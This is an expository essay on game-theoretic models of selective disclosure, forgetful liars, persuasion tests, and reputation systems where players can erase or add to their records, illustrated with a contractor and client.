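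Before she knows her scores, real gaps that clients know about don't change a contractor's average payment, which stays at 0.5. They can still help her if the client makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose he offers a fixed price and hires anyone whose estimated score is at least 0.4. With complete records, he hires the 60% who scored that much. If half of all records are missing, silent contractors average 0.41, so he hires everybody, including some who are hiding scores he would have rejected. If only 10% are missing (*p* = 0.1), silent contractors average about 0.27, so he rejects all of them and hires 54%. He starts hiring silent contractors when *p* reaches 4/9, or about 44%. A contractor who can openly set her own standard of record-keeping in advance therefore benefits from real gaps only if she makes them common, because occasional gaps lower her chance of being hired.

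The client may ask why the contractor keeps so few records. If contractors already know how good they are when they decide how many records to keep, the good ones will keep full records to stand out, and the unravelling starts again at that decision. It also matters whether the client can observe the decision. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a sender who decides how much evidence to acquire at a cost, and finds that the receiver always prefers the sender to do this in secret. When the sender does it openly, the receiver may learn nothing. If the client can see that the contractor collected no evidence, he can't hold her silence against her.

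Being able to hide failures can also lead a contractor to choose a worse method. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and clients pay 0.41 when she shows no certificate. She can use a safe method that always scores 0.5, or a risky one that scores 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. If the certificate survives, the risky method earns her 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.53 on average, so she prefers it to the safe method, even though its average score is only 0.2. Clients who foresee this will pay less when she shows no certificate, so she does worse work and still doesn't deceive them.

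### Whether listeners are suspicious enough

All this assumes that the client draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in the laboratory with a game in which a sender has private information and a receiver acts on what the sender discloses. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, so the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

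The researchers also asked participants about their beliefs. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. So the senders seem to have been responding sensibly to credulous receivers, rather than failing to follow the argument. Leaving out a bad job can therefore be a best response for the contractor, even when everyone knows that she remembers it.

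A few trusting clients are enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose every contractor has her certificate, but a share *t* of clients pay 0.5 for silence while the rest reason correctly, and she can't tell which kind she is facing. The cutoff then solves

*t* × ½ + (1 − *t*) × *c*/2 = *c*,

which gives *c* = *t* / (1 + *t*). If a quarter of clients are trusting, contractors hide the worst 20% of scores. Real gaps only move money between contractors when clients pay their estimates. Credulity raises what contractors earn on average, here from 0.50 to 0.52, at the trusting clients' expense.

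Company managers depart from the theory in the other direction, Smith notes, by often disclosing bad news. Smith cites an estimate by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that models of voluntary disclosure can't explain how often they do this. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear being sued if they delay. Neither motive exists in a one-off sale, so this evidence doesn't show that investors read silence correctly. Smith also doubts that the missing-information excuse fits earnings forecasts, since a firm is unlikely to know nothing useful about its own earnings. The excuse fits drug trials better, because outsiders don't know when the results arrive.

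### Announcing a strict rule

A client who suspects that silent contractors are hiding something might announce in advance that they will be paid nothing. Everyone with a certificate would then show it, but those who really forgot would also get nothing. In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) ask whether such commitments are worthwhile. In their games, an agent chooses which verifiable evidence to disclose and always wants the highest reward, while a principal wants the reward to fit the agent's true type. They prove that, under natural conditions, committing to a reward policy leads to the same outcome as choosing the reward after seeing the evidence.

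The contractor's case shows why. Suppose the client's loss is the square of the difference between what he pays and the true score, and he commits to paying *s* for silence. He can't then pay anyone less than *s*, because a contractor he offered less would stay silent. The best he can do is pay *s* to those who forgot or scored below *s*, and pay everyone else their true score. His expected loss is

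*p*[(*s* − ½)² + 1/12] + (1 − *p*)*s*³/3,

where 1/12 is the variance of the scores. The loss is smallest when its derivative is zero:

2*p*(*s* − ½) + (1 − *p*)*s*² = 0.

This rearranges to *s*² = *p*(1 − *s*)², which is the equation for the cutoff. So the best payment he could commit to is the one he would make anyway.

Paying too much or too little for silence can add substantially to his expected loss. At *p* = 0.1 the loss is 0.019 if he pays the cutoff for silence, 0.033 if he pays nothing, and 0.046 if he assumes every silent contractor has forgotten and pays 0.5. At *p* = 0.5 the losses are 0.057, 0.167 and 0.063, so paying nothing is the worse mistake when real forgetting is common.

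Among other conditions, Hart and colleagues require what they call the inherent prominence of truth. Without a condition like this, the client and the contractor could settle into the equilibrium in which he ignores whatever she shows, and he would then gain by committing to listen. The result also takes the evidence as given. If contractors decide how many records to keep, an early announcement can affect that decision. In the hiring example with half the records missing, a client who waits hires everyone. If he announces before the work starts that he will reject anyone without a certificate, contractors have a reason to keep their certificates, and he hires only the 60% he wants.

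## Questioning a liar who forgets the lie

Without the certificate, the contractor knows how her last job scored, but the client has only her word for it. He still pays her his best estimate of the score, and they still never deal again, so she wants that estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the true score.

If he asks her once, he learns nothing. Suppose the answer "0.9" raised his estimate more than any other answer. Every contractor would say "0.9", including those with terrible scores, and he would have to pay them all the average. Vague statements can convey some information in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), but they convey none here because this contractor wants the highest estimate whatever her score is.

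Asking someone a second time adds nothing if she can repeat her first answer. *Communication with Forgetful Liars* (Jehiel 2019, published in *Theoretical Economics* in 2021) works out what happens when liars forget what they said and so can't repeat it.

### How the liar guesses her own lie

The client asks for the score twice. A contractor who told the truth the first time remembers her answer, but one who lied remembers the job and not what she claimed, so she has to guess her first answer before giving a second.

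Jehiel assumes that she guesses what her own lie was from the lies other people tell. If 70% of the lies contractors tell in first interviews are "0.9", she thinks there is a 70% chance that she said "0.9". He has in mind someone who rarely faces such questions and so has no routine of her own, but who has heard what other liars say. He assumes that her other expectations are correct.

The client hears both answers and estimates the score as well as he can. If both answers give a score that he expected nobody to claim, he believes it. If the answers differ in a way he didn't expect, he assumes the worst and pays 0. Lying also carries a tiny penalty, so a contractor who would otherwise be indifferent tells the truth.

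### Three possible scores

Suppose the score is 0, 0.4 or 1, each equally likely. There are three equilibria in pure strategies, where nobody randomises. In the first, everybody tells the truth. In the second, the "modest lie", contractors who scored 0 claim 0.4 both times. In the third, the "bold lie", contractors who scored 0 or 0.4 claim 1 both times.

| | Payment if score is 0 | Payment if score is 0.4 | Payment if score is 1 | Client's expected squared error |
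|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Truth** | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Modest lie** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.027 |
| **Bold lie** | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.169 |

Under the modest lie, half of those who claim 0.4 really scored 0, so the client pays 0.2 for the claim. That is more than the 0 the liars would get for telling the truth. But why don't they claim 1, which the client would believe and pay in full?

Suppose one of them says "1" at the first interview. By the second, she has forgotten what she said. Every lie she has heard of is "0.4", so she is sure that she said "0.4" too, and she repeats it. The client hears "1" and then "0.4", and pays nothing. She can foresee this at the first interview, so she says "0.4" then instead. With a good memory, she would have said "1" both times and collected 1.

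Under the bold lie, everyone says "1" and the client pays 0.467, the average of the three scores. A contractor who scored 0.4 gains a little by joining in. The client learns no more by asking twice than he would by asking once.

If only contractors who scored 0 falsely claimed 1, the client would pay 0.5 for the claim. Contractors who scored 0.4 would then want to make it too, so this can't be an equilibrium.

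Jehiel's general condition covers all these cases. Let *h* be the common lie and *l* the highest score at which contractors tell it. The client pays *a*, the average over all scores up to *l* together with *h* itself. Let *l*⁺ be the next score above *l*, leaving out *h*, and ε the small cost of each lie. The pattern is an equilibrium if

*l* ≤ *a* − 2ε ≤ *l*⁺.

The left side means that everyone who lies wants to, and the right side means that nobody else does. For the modest lie, *l* = 0, *a* = 0.2 and *l*⁺ = 1, so the condition holds. For the bold lie, *l* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.467. There is no *l*⁺, so only the left side applies, and it holds if ε is below about 0.033. If only those who scored 0 claim 1, then *a* = 0.5 and *l*⁺ = 0.4, and the right side fails.

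The truthful equilibrium is fragile. When nobody else lies, a contractor who does has no examples of lies to help her guess what she claimed, so Jehiel has to assume that she later believes she claimed 0. If she thought she might have claimed something better, a contractor who scored 0 would do better by lying.

### Why there is only one lie

Jehiel proves that every pure-strategy equilibrium has either no lie or exactly one. (The proof rules out exact ties between sets of scores. Equally likely scores can produce such ties, so strictly one should shift the three probabilities a little.)

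At the second interview, all liars have the same belief about what they said before, and all want the highest payment, so they all give the same answer. Each liar can foresee this at the first interview, so she can lie without contradicting herself only if she gives that answer the first time too.

The score that liars claim must also be the true score of the best contractor who claims it. Otherwise that contractor would be grouping herself with people who scored worse, and would do better to tell the truth. This is the unravelling argument again. The outcome resembles Dye's equilibrium with missing certificates, except that here the liars can't be distinguished from a contractor whose true score is the one they claim.

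Only she gives the claim any value, and she is rare when there are many possible scores. In the next table, scores are equally spaced from 0 to 1 and equally likely, and the common lie is a perfect 1.

| Number of possible scores | Scores at which contractors lie | Payment for claiming 1 | Client's error, as a share of his error with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.32 | 57% |
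| 101 | 0 to 0.12 | 0.127 | 10% |
| 1,001 | 0 to 0.043 | 0.043 | 1% |

Jehiel proves that the client learns almost everything as the scale gets finer, if neighbouring scores get closer together and no score becomes far more likely than another. This holds whichever score serves as the common lie. In some equilibria, liars choose at random among several lies. They sometimes contradict themselves and do worse when they do, but the client still learns almost everything in the class of such equilibria that Jehiel studies.

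The contractor who really did a perfect job is underpaid. With 101 possible scores, the client pays her 0.127. She can't avoid this by claiming 0.99, because that would be a lie. She would forget what she had said, assume she had told the usual lie, and say "1" the next time she was asked.

### What the liar has to be ignorant of

Nearly all of this depends on how the liar guesses. If she knows her own habits, perhaps because clients question her every month, she can work out her lie from the truth. Jehiel gives an example in which low scores are paired with high ones, so a contractor who scored 0.2 always claims 0.8, one who scored 0.1 always claims 0.9, and so on. Even if she forgets claiming 0.8, she remembers scoring 0.2 and knows that she always claims 0.8 after that score. If all scores are about equally likely, the client's estimate is about 0.5 for every claim, and he learns nothing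 however fine the scale. Repeated questioning is therefore least useful against practised liars.

The equilibria also depend on what the liar hears about other people. In the main model she hears about their lies and knows that they are lies. Jehiel considers a variant in which she hears only people's first-interview answers, without being told which are true. In the three-score example, the modest lie is then no longer an equilibrium. Two-thirds of first answers would be "0.4" and one-third "1", so a liar at her second interview would expect ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.13 from saying "0.4" and ⅓ × 1 = 0.33 from saying "1". She would say "1", and anticipating this, she would have said "1" in the first interview too. Truth-telling fails in the same way, which leaves only the bold lie. On the finer scales in the second table, the equilibria survive because no honest answer is more common than "1".

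A liar could also write her story down. Jehiel points out that with perfect recall the outcome is the same as with a single round of talk, which here means that the client learns nothing. A notebook costs very little, so the result that relies on forgetting fits a suspect in an interview room better than a contractor with an office. Vague memories make no difference when there is only one lie, because the liar is already certain of what she said. The assumption behind that certainty is strong. In the model, a contractor who claimed 1 and half remembers doing so would dismiss the memory because everyone else says "0.4".

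The model doesn't account for honest people forgetting. Suppose that under the modest lie, contractors who tell the truth sometimes slip and give two different answers, equally often at each score, and the client learns only that the answers conflict. Liars never contradict themselves, so he can infer from a conflict that the contractor scored either 0.4 or 1, and he should pay 0.7. But then a contractor who scored 0 would contradict herself on purpose. Jehiel acknowledges that no pure-strategy equilibrium exists if the client values conflicting answers too highly. He also suggests that, where memories can change, a listener should count two answers as inconsistent only if such a change couldn't explain them.

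### Liars who want different things

The proof that there is only one lie also requires all liars to want the same thing. Suppose instead that a contractor wants the client to overrate her by exactly 0.1, because a much higher rating would bring her jobs she can't finish. Her loss is the square of the difference between the client's rating and that ideal. Her true score is equally likely to be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1.

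Two lies can now coexist. Contractors who scored 0 claim 0.2, and the client estimates their score at 0.1. Those who scored 0.8 claim 1, and he estimates theirs at 0.9. Both groups get exactly the rating they want. At the second interview, each liar thinks she is equally likely to have said "0.2" or "1". But the contractor who scored 0 would much rather be rated 0.1 than 0.9, so she says "0.2" again. The contractor who scored 0.8 has the opposite preference, so she says "1" again.

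But neither of them knows she is safe. Jehiel imagines that the client occasionally offers a liar the chance to confess in return for a rating close to the truth. The contractor who scored 0.8 would take the offer, because she thinks there is an even chance she is about to contradict herself and get a rating of 0. If she remembered her first answer, she would refuse, since repeating it would get her the 0.9 she wants. So the offer can draw confessions even from liars who would have stayed consistent. Jehiel shows that with finely spaced scores, the second lie disappears and the client again learns nearly everything.

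### Which questions to ask

A contractor who falsely claims a perfect job will probably remember claiming it, just as a guilty suspect remembers pleading innocence, but she is more likely to forget the details. Jehiel therefore extends the model to a score made up of two marks, say for plumbing and for finish. At the first interview, the client asks for both marks in random order. At the second, he asks for one of them, chosen at random. A liar remembers the total she claimed but not how she split it between the two marks.

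A pure-strategy equilibrium still has at most one lie. The liars can keep their answers consistent with it by splitting the total evenly. If they all claim 0.2 for plumbing and 0.2 for finish, "0.2" is the right answer to either question. They can't do the same for several totals, because the halves would differ and they wouldn't know which one to repeat.

If the client always asks about plumbing, though, the liars can all give plumbing a 0 and adjust the finish mark to reach whatever total they like. They then know what to say at the second interview and can lie as freely as if their memories were perfect. So a second interview only works if the contractor can't predict the question.

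Jehiel connects this to work by the psychologist Aldert Vrij and colleagues. In a 2011 article, they argued that a liar's memory of an invented answer may be less stable than a truth-teller's memory of the event, which is the premise of Jehiel's model. In experiments published in 2008, they found that asking people to recall an event in reverse order made lies easier to detect. This supports asking demanding questions, but it doesn't test the equilibrium. Under both the modest and the bold lie, the questions work by discouraging other lies. No liar ever contradicts herself, so an investigator who took consistent answers as a sign of honesty would believe every liar.

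### Announcing the test in advance

In the evidence games of Hart and colleagues, the client gained nothing by committing himself in advance, and with forgetful liars he can lose by it. Suppose he promises to pay any consistent claim at face value and nothing for a contradiction. If everyone claims 1, every liar knows what to repeat, and the client has to pay them all 1. In the three-score example, his expected squared error is then 0.453, much worse than if he had asked nothing. Without the promise, he would respond to everyone claiming 1 by cutting the payment to 0.467. The truthful equilibrium still exists under the promise, but he can't make contractors choose it.

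Announcing the rules can also show people which lie to tell. *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2012) opens with a man outside a full bar in Tel Aviv. The hostess told him he could get in only if he was meeting a friend inside, so he said he was. In the paper's model, the listener publishes a set of conditions and must accept anyone whose answers meet them. The speaker forgets nothing but has difficulty making up answers that pass.

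If her true answers pass, she gives them. If not, she finds a condition that they break, changes the answer that the condition requires her to change, and checks whether the new set passes. If it doesn't, she goes back to her true answers and tries another condition. If no condition leads to a set that passes, she tells the truth and fails.

Suppose the client describes three problems that might come up on site and asks whether the contractor would stop work and consult him. He will hire someone who always would or someone who never would, but not someone unpredictable. He could publish this condition in several ways:

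- "Your second and third answers must match your first." A contractor whose honest answers are yes, no, no changes the last two and passes. So does every other unpredictable contractor.
- "Your second answer must match your first, and your third must match your second." The same contractor breaks only the first half of this. She changes her second answer, which gives yes, yes, no, and she fails. But four of the six unpredictable patterns still lead to a lie that passes.
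- "Going round in a circle, if two neighbouring answers differ, the next one must match the later of the two." Now nobody unpredictable gets through.

All three versions accept the same answers, yes to everything or no to everything. They differ in where they send a liar. Under the circular rule, yes, no, no leads to yes, yes, no. A contractor for whom *that* is the truth finds herself directed to no, yes, no, and so on through all six unpredictable patterns and back to the beginning. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies". They prove that a client can accept all the right people, and let them pass by telling the truth, exactly when every connected group of patterns he wants to reject contains such a circle. (Two patterns are connected if he can get from one to the other by changing one answer at a time without passing through a pattern he wants to accept.)

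No set of allowed conditions can pick out the contractors who would consult the client on exactly one of the three problems. In other cases, the client can accept the right people only if some of them lie, so a test can select well without producing honest reports.

The circular rule works only if the contractor starts from the truth and looks just one step ahead. A contractor who could think further ahead would see that "yes, yes, yes" always passes. Glazer and Rubinstein say their experiments support the main features of the procedure, but they describe some of its details as arbitrary and don't claim it predicts exactly what people do. They also assume that the speaker has little time and no expert advice. A contractor who can ask a friend what to say is in the same position as the liar with a notebook.

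## Cooperation when players can edit their own records

A client who doubts a contractor's story can check the contractor's record instead. In Takahashi's model, strangers cooperate because each can see an accurate list of the other's past actions. Real portfolios and review pages are less reliable because the people they describe partly control them. A contractor can offer an unhappy client a gift card to take down a review, or ask a cousin to write a good one. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei lets players edit their records and finds that cooperation almost disappears if the players live long enough.

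In every period, players from a very large population meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each action produces a signal, such as a review, which may be wrong. Before meeting her next partner, a player can freely edit her record by erasing real signals or adding invented ones. Her partner sees the edited record, but not her age or what she changed. He knows how people edit their records and allows for it.

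A player stays in the game after each period with probability *s*, so she plays for 1/(1 − *s*) periods on average. Newcomers replace those who leave. As before, δ is *s* multiplied by the player's patience.

Pei proves an anti-folk theorem, a result that players can't sustain cooperation under stated conditions, both for players who can only erase records and for players who can only add them. This holds even though each case seems to leave room for cooperation. A contractor who can only erase reviews can't invent good ones, so clients could reward her for having many good reviews. A contractor who can only add reviews can't hide bad ones, so clients could punish her for those.

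### Why erasing ends cooperation

Let *V*(*r*) be the average payoff per period that a player with record *r* can expect from now on. She can always defect today and erase the signal, which lets her start tomorrow with *r* again. That is worth

(1 − δ)*u*(defect) + δ*V*(*r*).

If she cooperates, she gets

(1 − δ)*u*(cooperate) + δE[*V*(*r*′)],

where *r*′ is the best record she can show tomorrow and E is the average over the signals she might receive. She cooperates only if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means

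E[*V*(*r*′)] − *V*(*r*) ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × [*u*(defect) − *u*(cooperate)].

With the payoffs used so far (5, 3, 1 and 0), she gains 2 today by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector, so the last bracket is at least 1. At δ = 0.9, each act of cooperation must therefore raise her value by at least 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

Her value also never falls, since she can erase any new signal and keep the record she had. The increases therefore add up over her life, and there is a limit to how far they can go. She can guarantee herself 1 by always defecting, and she can't average more than 5, so the total increase is at most 4. The expected number of times she cooperates in her whole life is then at most

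4 × 0.9/0.1 = 36.

Cooperation at any moment is highest when players cooperate in their first 36 periods and never again. The share of the population cooperating is then 1 − *s*³⁶. The next table keeps δ at 0.9 and varies the length of life.

| Expected working life (periods) | Upper limit on the share of cooperative actions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 84% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.36% |

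The proof doesn't depend on how many kinds of signal there are or how accurate they are. The result also holds if partners see only a summary of the record, such as the number of good and bad reviews.

Everyone defecting and nobody editing their records is still an equilibrium. Honest reporting can therefore survive here, as it did in the single-round game, because nobody acts on the reports. But long-lived players can't sustain value-consistent behaviour. Cooperation can collapse without anyone lying, because erasing a record is only omission, which isn't a lie in Sobel's sense.

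### How long is a long life?

The limit depends on how long players live compared with how far ahead they look. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, a player can cooperate up to 396 times, which is 3.9% of the actions in a population with 10,000-period lives. The theorem covers cases where patience is fixed and lifespan grows, or where both grow but lifespan grows faster.

This matters when applying the theorem to a busy seller. Suppose a shop makes 1,000 sales a year, expects to last ten years and discounts the future by about 10% a year. If each sale is one period, the shop's expected life is 10,000 periods, but it hardly discounts from one sale to the next. Its δ is about 0.9998, and the upper limit on cooperation is 86%. Shortening the periods therefore doesn't tighten the limit. The theorem applies most strongly to agents that last far longer than they plan ahead, such as an old firm whose managers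 care mainly about this year's results.

Erasing rules out full cooperation even at the most favourable combination of patience and lifespan. With these payoffs, Pei's formula gives an upper limit of 1 − e⁻⁴, or about 98%. Pei doesn't know how close to that limit players can get.

### Adding good reviews

If players can add signals to their records but not erase them, a player's value never rises over time. Any record *r*′ that she expects to show tomorrow contains everything in today's record *r*, so she could add the missing signals and show *r*′ today. Therefore *r* must be worth at least as much as *r*′.

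She can't expect to gain value by cooperating, so she cooperates only to avoid losing it. At δ = 0.9, defecting must lower her value by at least 0.11 from its present level, on average, to deter her.

If signals are perfect, a player who cooperates never gets a bad signal, so full cooperation can survive. Pei gives an equilibrium in which players cooperate as long as neither record contains a defection. A player who has defected gains nothing by adding good signals, because the bad signal stays on her record.

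These strategies require a client who meets a cheat to defect, but that puts a defection on his own record, and everyone stops trusting him. He would rather accept 0 today and go on earning 3. The strategies are still a Nash equilibrium because nobody cheats when everyone follows them, so the client never faces this choice.

Noise removes the equilibrium altogether. Suppose one review in ten is wrong. A contractor who does good work then gets a bad review 10% of the time, compared with 90% for one who cuts corners. Bad reviews must lower a contractor's value enough to deter cheating, so they also hurt honest contractors, who receive them one-ninth as often. Each act of cooperation therefore lowers her value by at least a ninth of 0.11 on average. Her value can fall by at most 4 in total, so she cooperates at most 36 × 9 = 324 times, or 3.2% of the actions in a population with 10,000-period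 lives. If only one review in a hundred is wrong, the limit rises to 30%, so the result weakens considerably even while reviews are still imperfect.

### Substitutes and complements

Players can't cooperate if their lifespans are very short, because they have too little future to protect. They also can't if their lifespans are very long, because they eventually have nothing more to gain from a good record. For lifespans in between, whether they can cooperate depends on the payoffs.

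In the standard payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. A player therefore gives up less by cooperating when the partner defects, and economists call actions with this property substitutes. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 3.5 instead of 5, defecting would gain 0.5 against a cooperator and still 1 against a defector. A player would then give up less by cooperating when the partner cooperates, which makes the actions complements.

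| | Substitutes (cheating pays 5) | Complements (cheating pays 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Players can only erase** | Some cooperation possible | None |
| **Players can only add, and signals are noisy** | None | Some cooperation possible |

These results are for equilibria that survive small, privately observed random variations in each player's payoffs. They also assume that a signal depends only on the player's own action. The two "some" entries require fairly patient players with intermediate lifespans and nearly accurate signals. The two "none" entries hold for every lifespan.

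When players can erase parts of their records, a player with the best possible record has no reason to cooperate, because her value can't rise any further. Anyone who sees her record knows she will defect, yet partners must still treat her better than other players for the record to be worth having. They may be willing to if actions are strategic substitutes, because they then give up less by cooperating with a defector than with a cooperator. With strategic complements they give up more, so players with the best record receive the least cooperation, and nobody wants that record.

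When players can erase signals and their actions are substitutes, Pei's equilibrium divides them into juniors, who have no good signal on their records, and seniors, who have at least one. Seniors always defect. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and sometimes with each other, to earn their first good signal. If lives average 20 periods, δ is 0.9 and signals are accurate, solving Pei's conditions gives a population in which about 5% of players are juniors, who cooperate with each other about 8% of the time. Each player cooperates once, then defects and benefits from newcomers' cooperation. Only 5% of all actions are cooperative, and a newcomer can expect an average payoff of 1.09, compared with 1 if everyone always defected.

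At δ = 0.9 this pattern works only if lives average less than 37 periods. If they are longer, there are too few juniors to make seniority worth earning. A platform could create more juniors by wiping records at random, since a player with a wiped record is in a newcomer's position. Pei notes that the extreme form of the theorem may then fail, though the ceiling of 98% remains.

In the equilibrium for adding and complements, seniors are instead players with at least one bad signal, and everyone defects against them. Juniors have clean records and sometimes cooperate with one another. If cheating yields 3.5, lives average two periods and players are almost perfectly patient, two-thirds of players have clean records. When two of them meet, they cooperate three-quarters of the time, so a third of all actions are cooperative.

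When players can't edit their records, strategic complements help sustain cooperation. Clark and colleagues found that long-lived players could cooperate almost fully if the payoff from cheating was below 4. At a payoff of 3.5, letting players erase their records eliminates cooperation. At 5, Clark and colleagues found that universal defection was the only strict equilibrium without editing, but letting players erase their records allows a little cooperation.

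### When most contractors are honest

So far every player has been an opportunist. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei supposes that some sellers are honest types, who always do good work and never erase anything from their records. Each seller deals with a new client every period. Even if most sellers are honest, a few opportunists can remove almost everything that honest sellers gain from their reputation.

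Suppose a contractor's clients choose between a large order and a small one. A large order is worth 2 more to her than a small one, and good work costs her 1 more than bad work. If she gets 0 for bad work on a small order, she gets 1 for good work on a large order and 2 for bad work on a large order. A client prefers to place a large order only if he thinks the chance of good work is at least 50%. An opportunist can erase a bad job for 0.5. Nine contractors in ten are honest, working lives average 10,000 periods and δ is 0.9.

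If nobody could erase, a patient enough opportunist could average close to 1 by imitating the honest type. Clients would become convinced after a limited number of good jobs. With erasing, Pei shows that the opportunist averages at most

(1 − δ)*c*/δ = 0.1 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.056,

where *c* is the cost of erasing. An honest contractor with the same payoffs does no better, because the opportunist could have copied her.

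The proof is by contradiction. If an opportunist strictly preferred to erase a bad first job, the length of the good record that opportunists build up would have to meet two incompatible conditions.

- **It can't be long.** An opportunist can do bad work and erase it, which saves 0.5 compared with doing good work. So each extra good job on the record has to raise its value by at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Its value can't exceed 2, so it builds a record of at most 40 good jobs.
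- **It has to be long.** An opportunist who always cheats and erases has an empty record for life. An honest contractor has one only on her first job. Among contractors with empty records, opportunists would then outnumber honest ones by more than 1,000 to 1, although nine contractors in ten are honest. Clients would place only small orders with them, and an empty record wouldn't be worth paying to keep. To prevent this, opportunists with empty records must do good work at least 9% of the time, so that enough of them move on. Pei shows that this percentage can fall by at most 0.01 points with each further job on the record, and it has to reach zero by the end. That takes more than 900 jobs.

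An opportunist therefore can't strictly prefer to erase its first bad job. Some opportunists cheat openly at the start, leaving the bad job on their records, and clients never trust them again. This lowers the share of opportunists among contractors with empty records. Since an opportunist can do no better than cheat openly, its total payoff equals what it gets from that one job, which is at most *c*/δ, or 0.56.

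Honest contractors eventually earn trust, and an opportunist with a long enough good record would earn more than the 1 it could get by always being honest. But earning trust takes so long that, at δ = 0.9, the rewards count for little at the start. The clients lose much less. With every client weighted equally, they average about 0.9, almost what they would get if they could see each contractor's type, because most of them meet honest contractors who proved themselves long ago. Clients who come while contractors are still earning trust do considerably worse.

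Contractors in this example would do better without records. Nine in ten are honest, so clients with no information would place large orders with everyone. Honest contractors would then average 1 instead of at most 0.056. Clients would average 0.85 instead of 0.9, assuming they lose 0.5 when a large order is done badly. The first version of the paper considers honest sellers who commit to showing only part of their records. Pei proves there that, when sellers are sufficiently long-lived, no such policy gives opportunists more than they would get if clients saw nothing.

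The collapse again depends on players' lives being long relative to their patience. If players discount the future only because they may leave the game, the collapse is certain only when honest types are rare enough. When honest types are common enough, some equilibria give an opportunist an average payoff of almost 1.5 in this example.

Pei compares the model with evidence from online markets. Nosko and Tadelis found that more than 99% of eBay reviews were positive, although many more buyers had complained to customer service than that would suggest. Sellers may have removed bad reviews, or unhappy buyers may never have posted them. Pei cites other work showing that buyers withhold bad reviews for fear of retaliation, so the evidence doesn't establish that sellers erased them.

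### Clearing a single bad mark

Erasing records can do damage even when agents live short lives. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, each agent plays only twice, first when young against an old partner and then when old against a young one. A young agent who defects against a cooperator gets a stigma, a single bad mark that only her next partner sees. Honest agents cooperate unless their partner has a stigma. Strategic agents always defect when old, because they have no games left, but when young they may cooperate to keep their records clear.

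The payoffs are 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and *b* for cheating a cooperator. A strategic agent who cooperates with a defector loses an amount between 0 and 1 that varies by agent and that only she knows. Suppose *b* is 1.5 and 40% of agents are honest. A young agent who cheats an honest partner gains 0.5 now. But if she stays unmarked, she can cheat a trusting partner in old age and get 1.5. In equilibrium, 41% of strategic young agents cooperate with an unmarked partner.

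If one mark in ten disappears before the next meeting, the model's equation gives 17% instead of 41%. If one in six disappears, no strategic agent cooperates. At that point only the honest 40% would reward a strategic agent for a clear record, so the reward she protects by cooperating is 5/6 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.5, which equals her gain from cheating.

When temptation is higher, two outcomes can be stable, one where all strategic young agents cooperate with unmarked partners and one where none do. With *b* = 3 and 60% honest agents, clearing more than one mark in nine removes the cooperative outcome. If every mark disappears, strategic agents defect whatever the other numbers are.

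In this model, marks are cleared by chance. If agents could freely clear their own marks, they would always do so, which is equivalent to clearing every mark. In Pei's model, a little cooperation could survive erasing because players still had to earn good signals. Here the record contains only bad marks, so once agents can erase them, cooperating no longer gives them a better record.

### Starting again under a new name

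A contractor who can't delete individual reviews may be able to close her business and open another under a new name. Friedman and Resnick study this way of erasing a whole record at once in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They recount a newspaper report of a woman who joined an online group for people with eating disorders and invented a history of illness and abuse. When members found out, she moved to other groups with new stories.

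In this model, each name has a public history, and anyone can take a new name for free. If people trusted newcomers, a player could cheat, change her name and cheat again. So newcomers have to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who defect against them. After that, they count as established themselves.

Suppose the payoffs are standard, lives average ten periods, and players discount only for the chance of leaving, so δ is 0.9. A tenth of the players are then newcomers. Established players cooperate with each other and exploit newcomers, earning an average of 3.2 per period. Newcomers cooperate with everyone, including each other, and average 0.3 in their first period. An established player who cheats another gains 2 in that period. If she then restarts under a new name, she earns 0.3 instead of 3.2 in the next period, a discounted loss of 0.9 × 2.9 = 2.61, so cheating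 leaves her worse off. The average payoff across all players is 2.91, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

Restarting does far less harm than selective erasing because it destroys good reviews along with the bad. Pei's argument starts from the fact that a player can defect and still show today's record tomorrow. A player who restarts can't do that, because she can escape punishment only by giving up the standing she has earned. Clients can therefore make that standing valuable enough to protect.

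Trusting newcomers, and penalizing them only when someone has recently cheated, would be better still. Friedman and Resnick show that this works if nobody makes mistakes. But if players occasionally defect by accident, or a few enjoy causing trouble, no equilibrium achieves much more cooperation than penalizing all newcomers. They therefore regard distrust of strangers as unavoidable when players can easily change their names.

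A fee for each new name could replace the dues. In the example, a fee of about 2.2 would be enough to deter cheating. The fee transfers money rather than wasting it, but it keeps out people who would gain less than the fee from taking part. Friedman and Resnick also propose giving each person one anonymous name per community that they can never replace. Players would choose such a name if they could, because others would then know they can't abandon their record.

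### What the contractor can edit and what the client can see

Editing is free in Pei's community model and costs little in the reputation model. Pei (2026) proves in *Online Appendix* that if erasing the record of a bad job costs more than doing a good one, a patient opportunist again earns close to what an honest reputation is worth and never erases anything. In the kitchen trade, a gift card costs much less than a properly fitted kitchen, so the discouraging result for low editing costs seems more relevant. But a client who demanded the full cost of the repairs before taking down a review would restore the contractor's reason to do the job properly.

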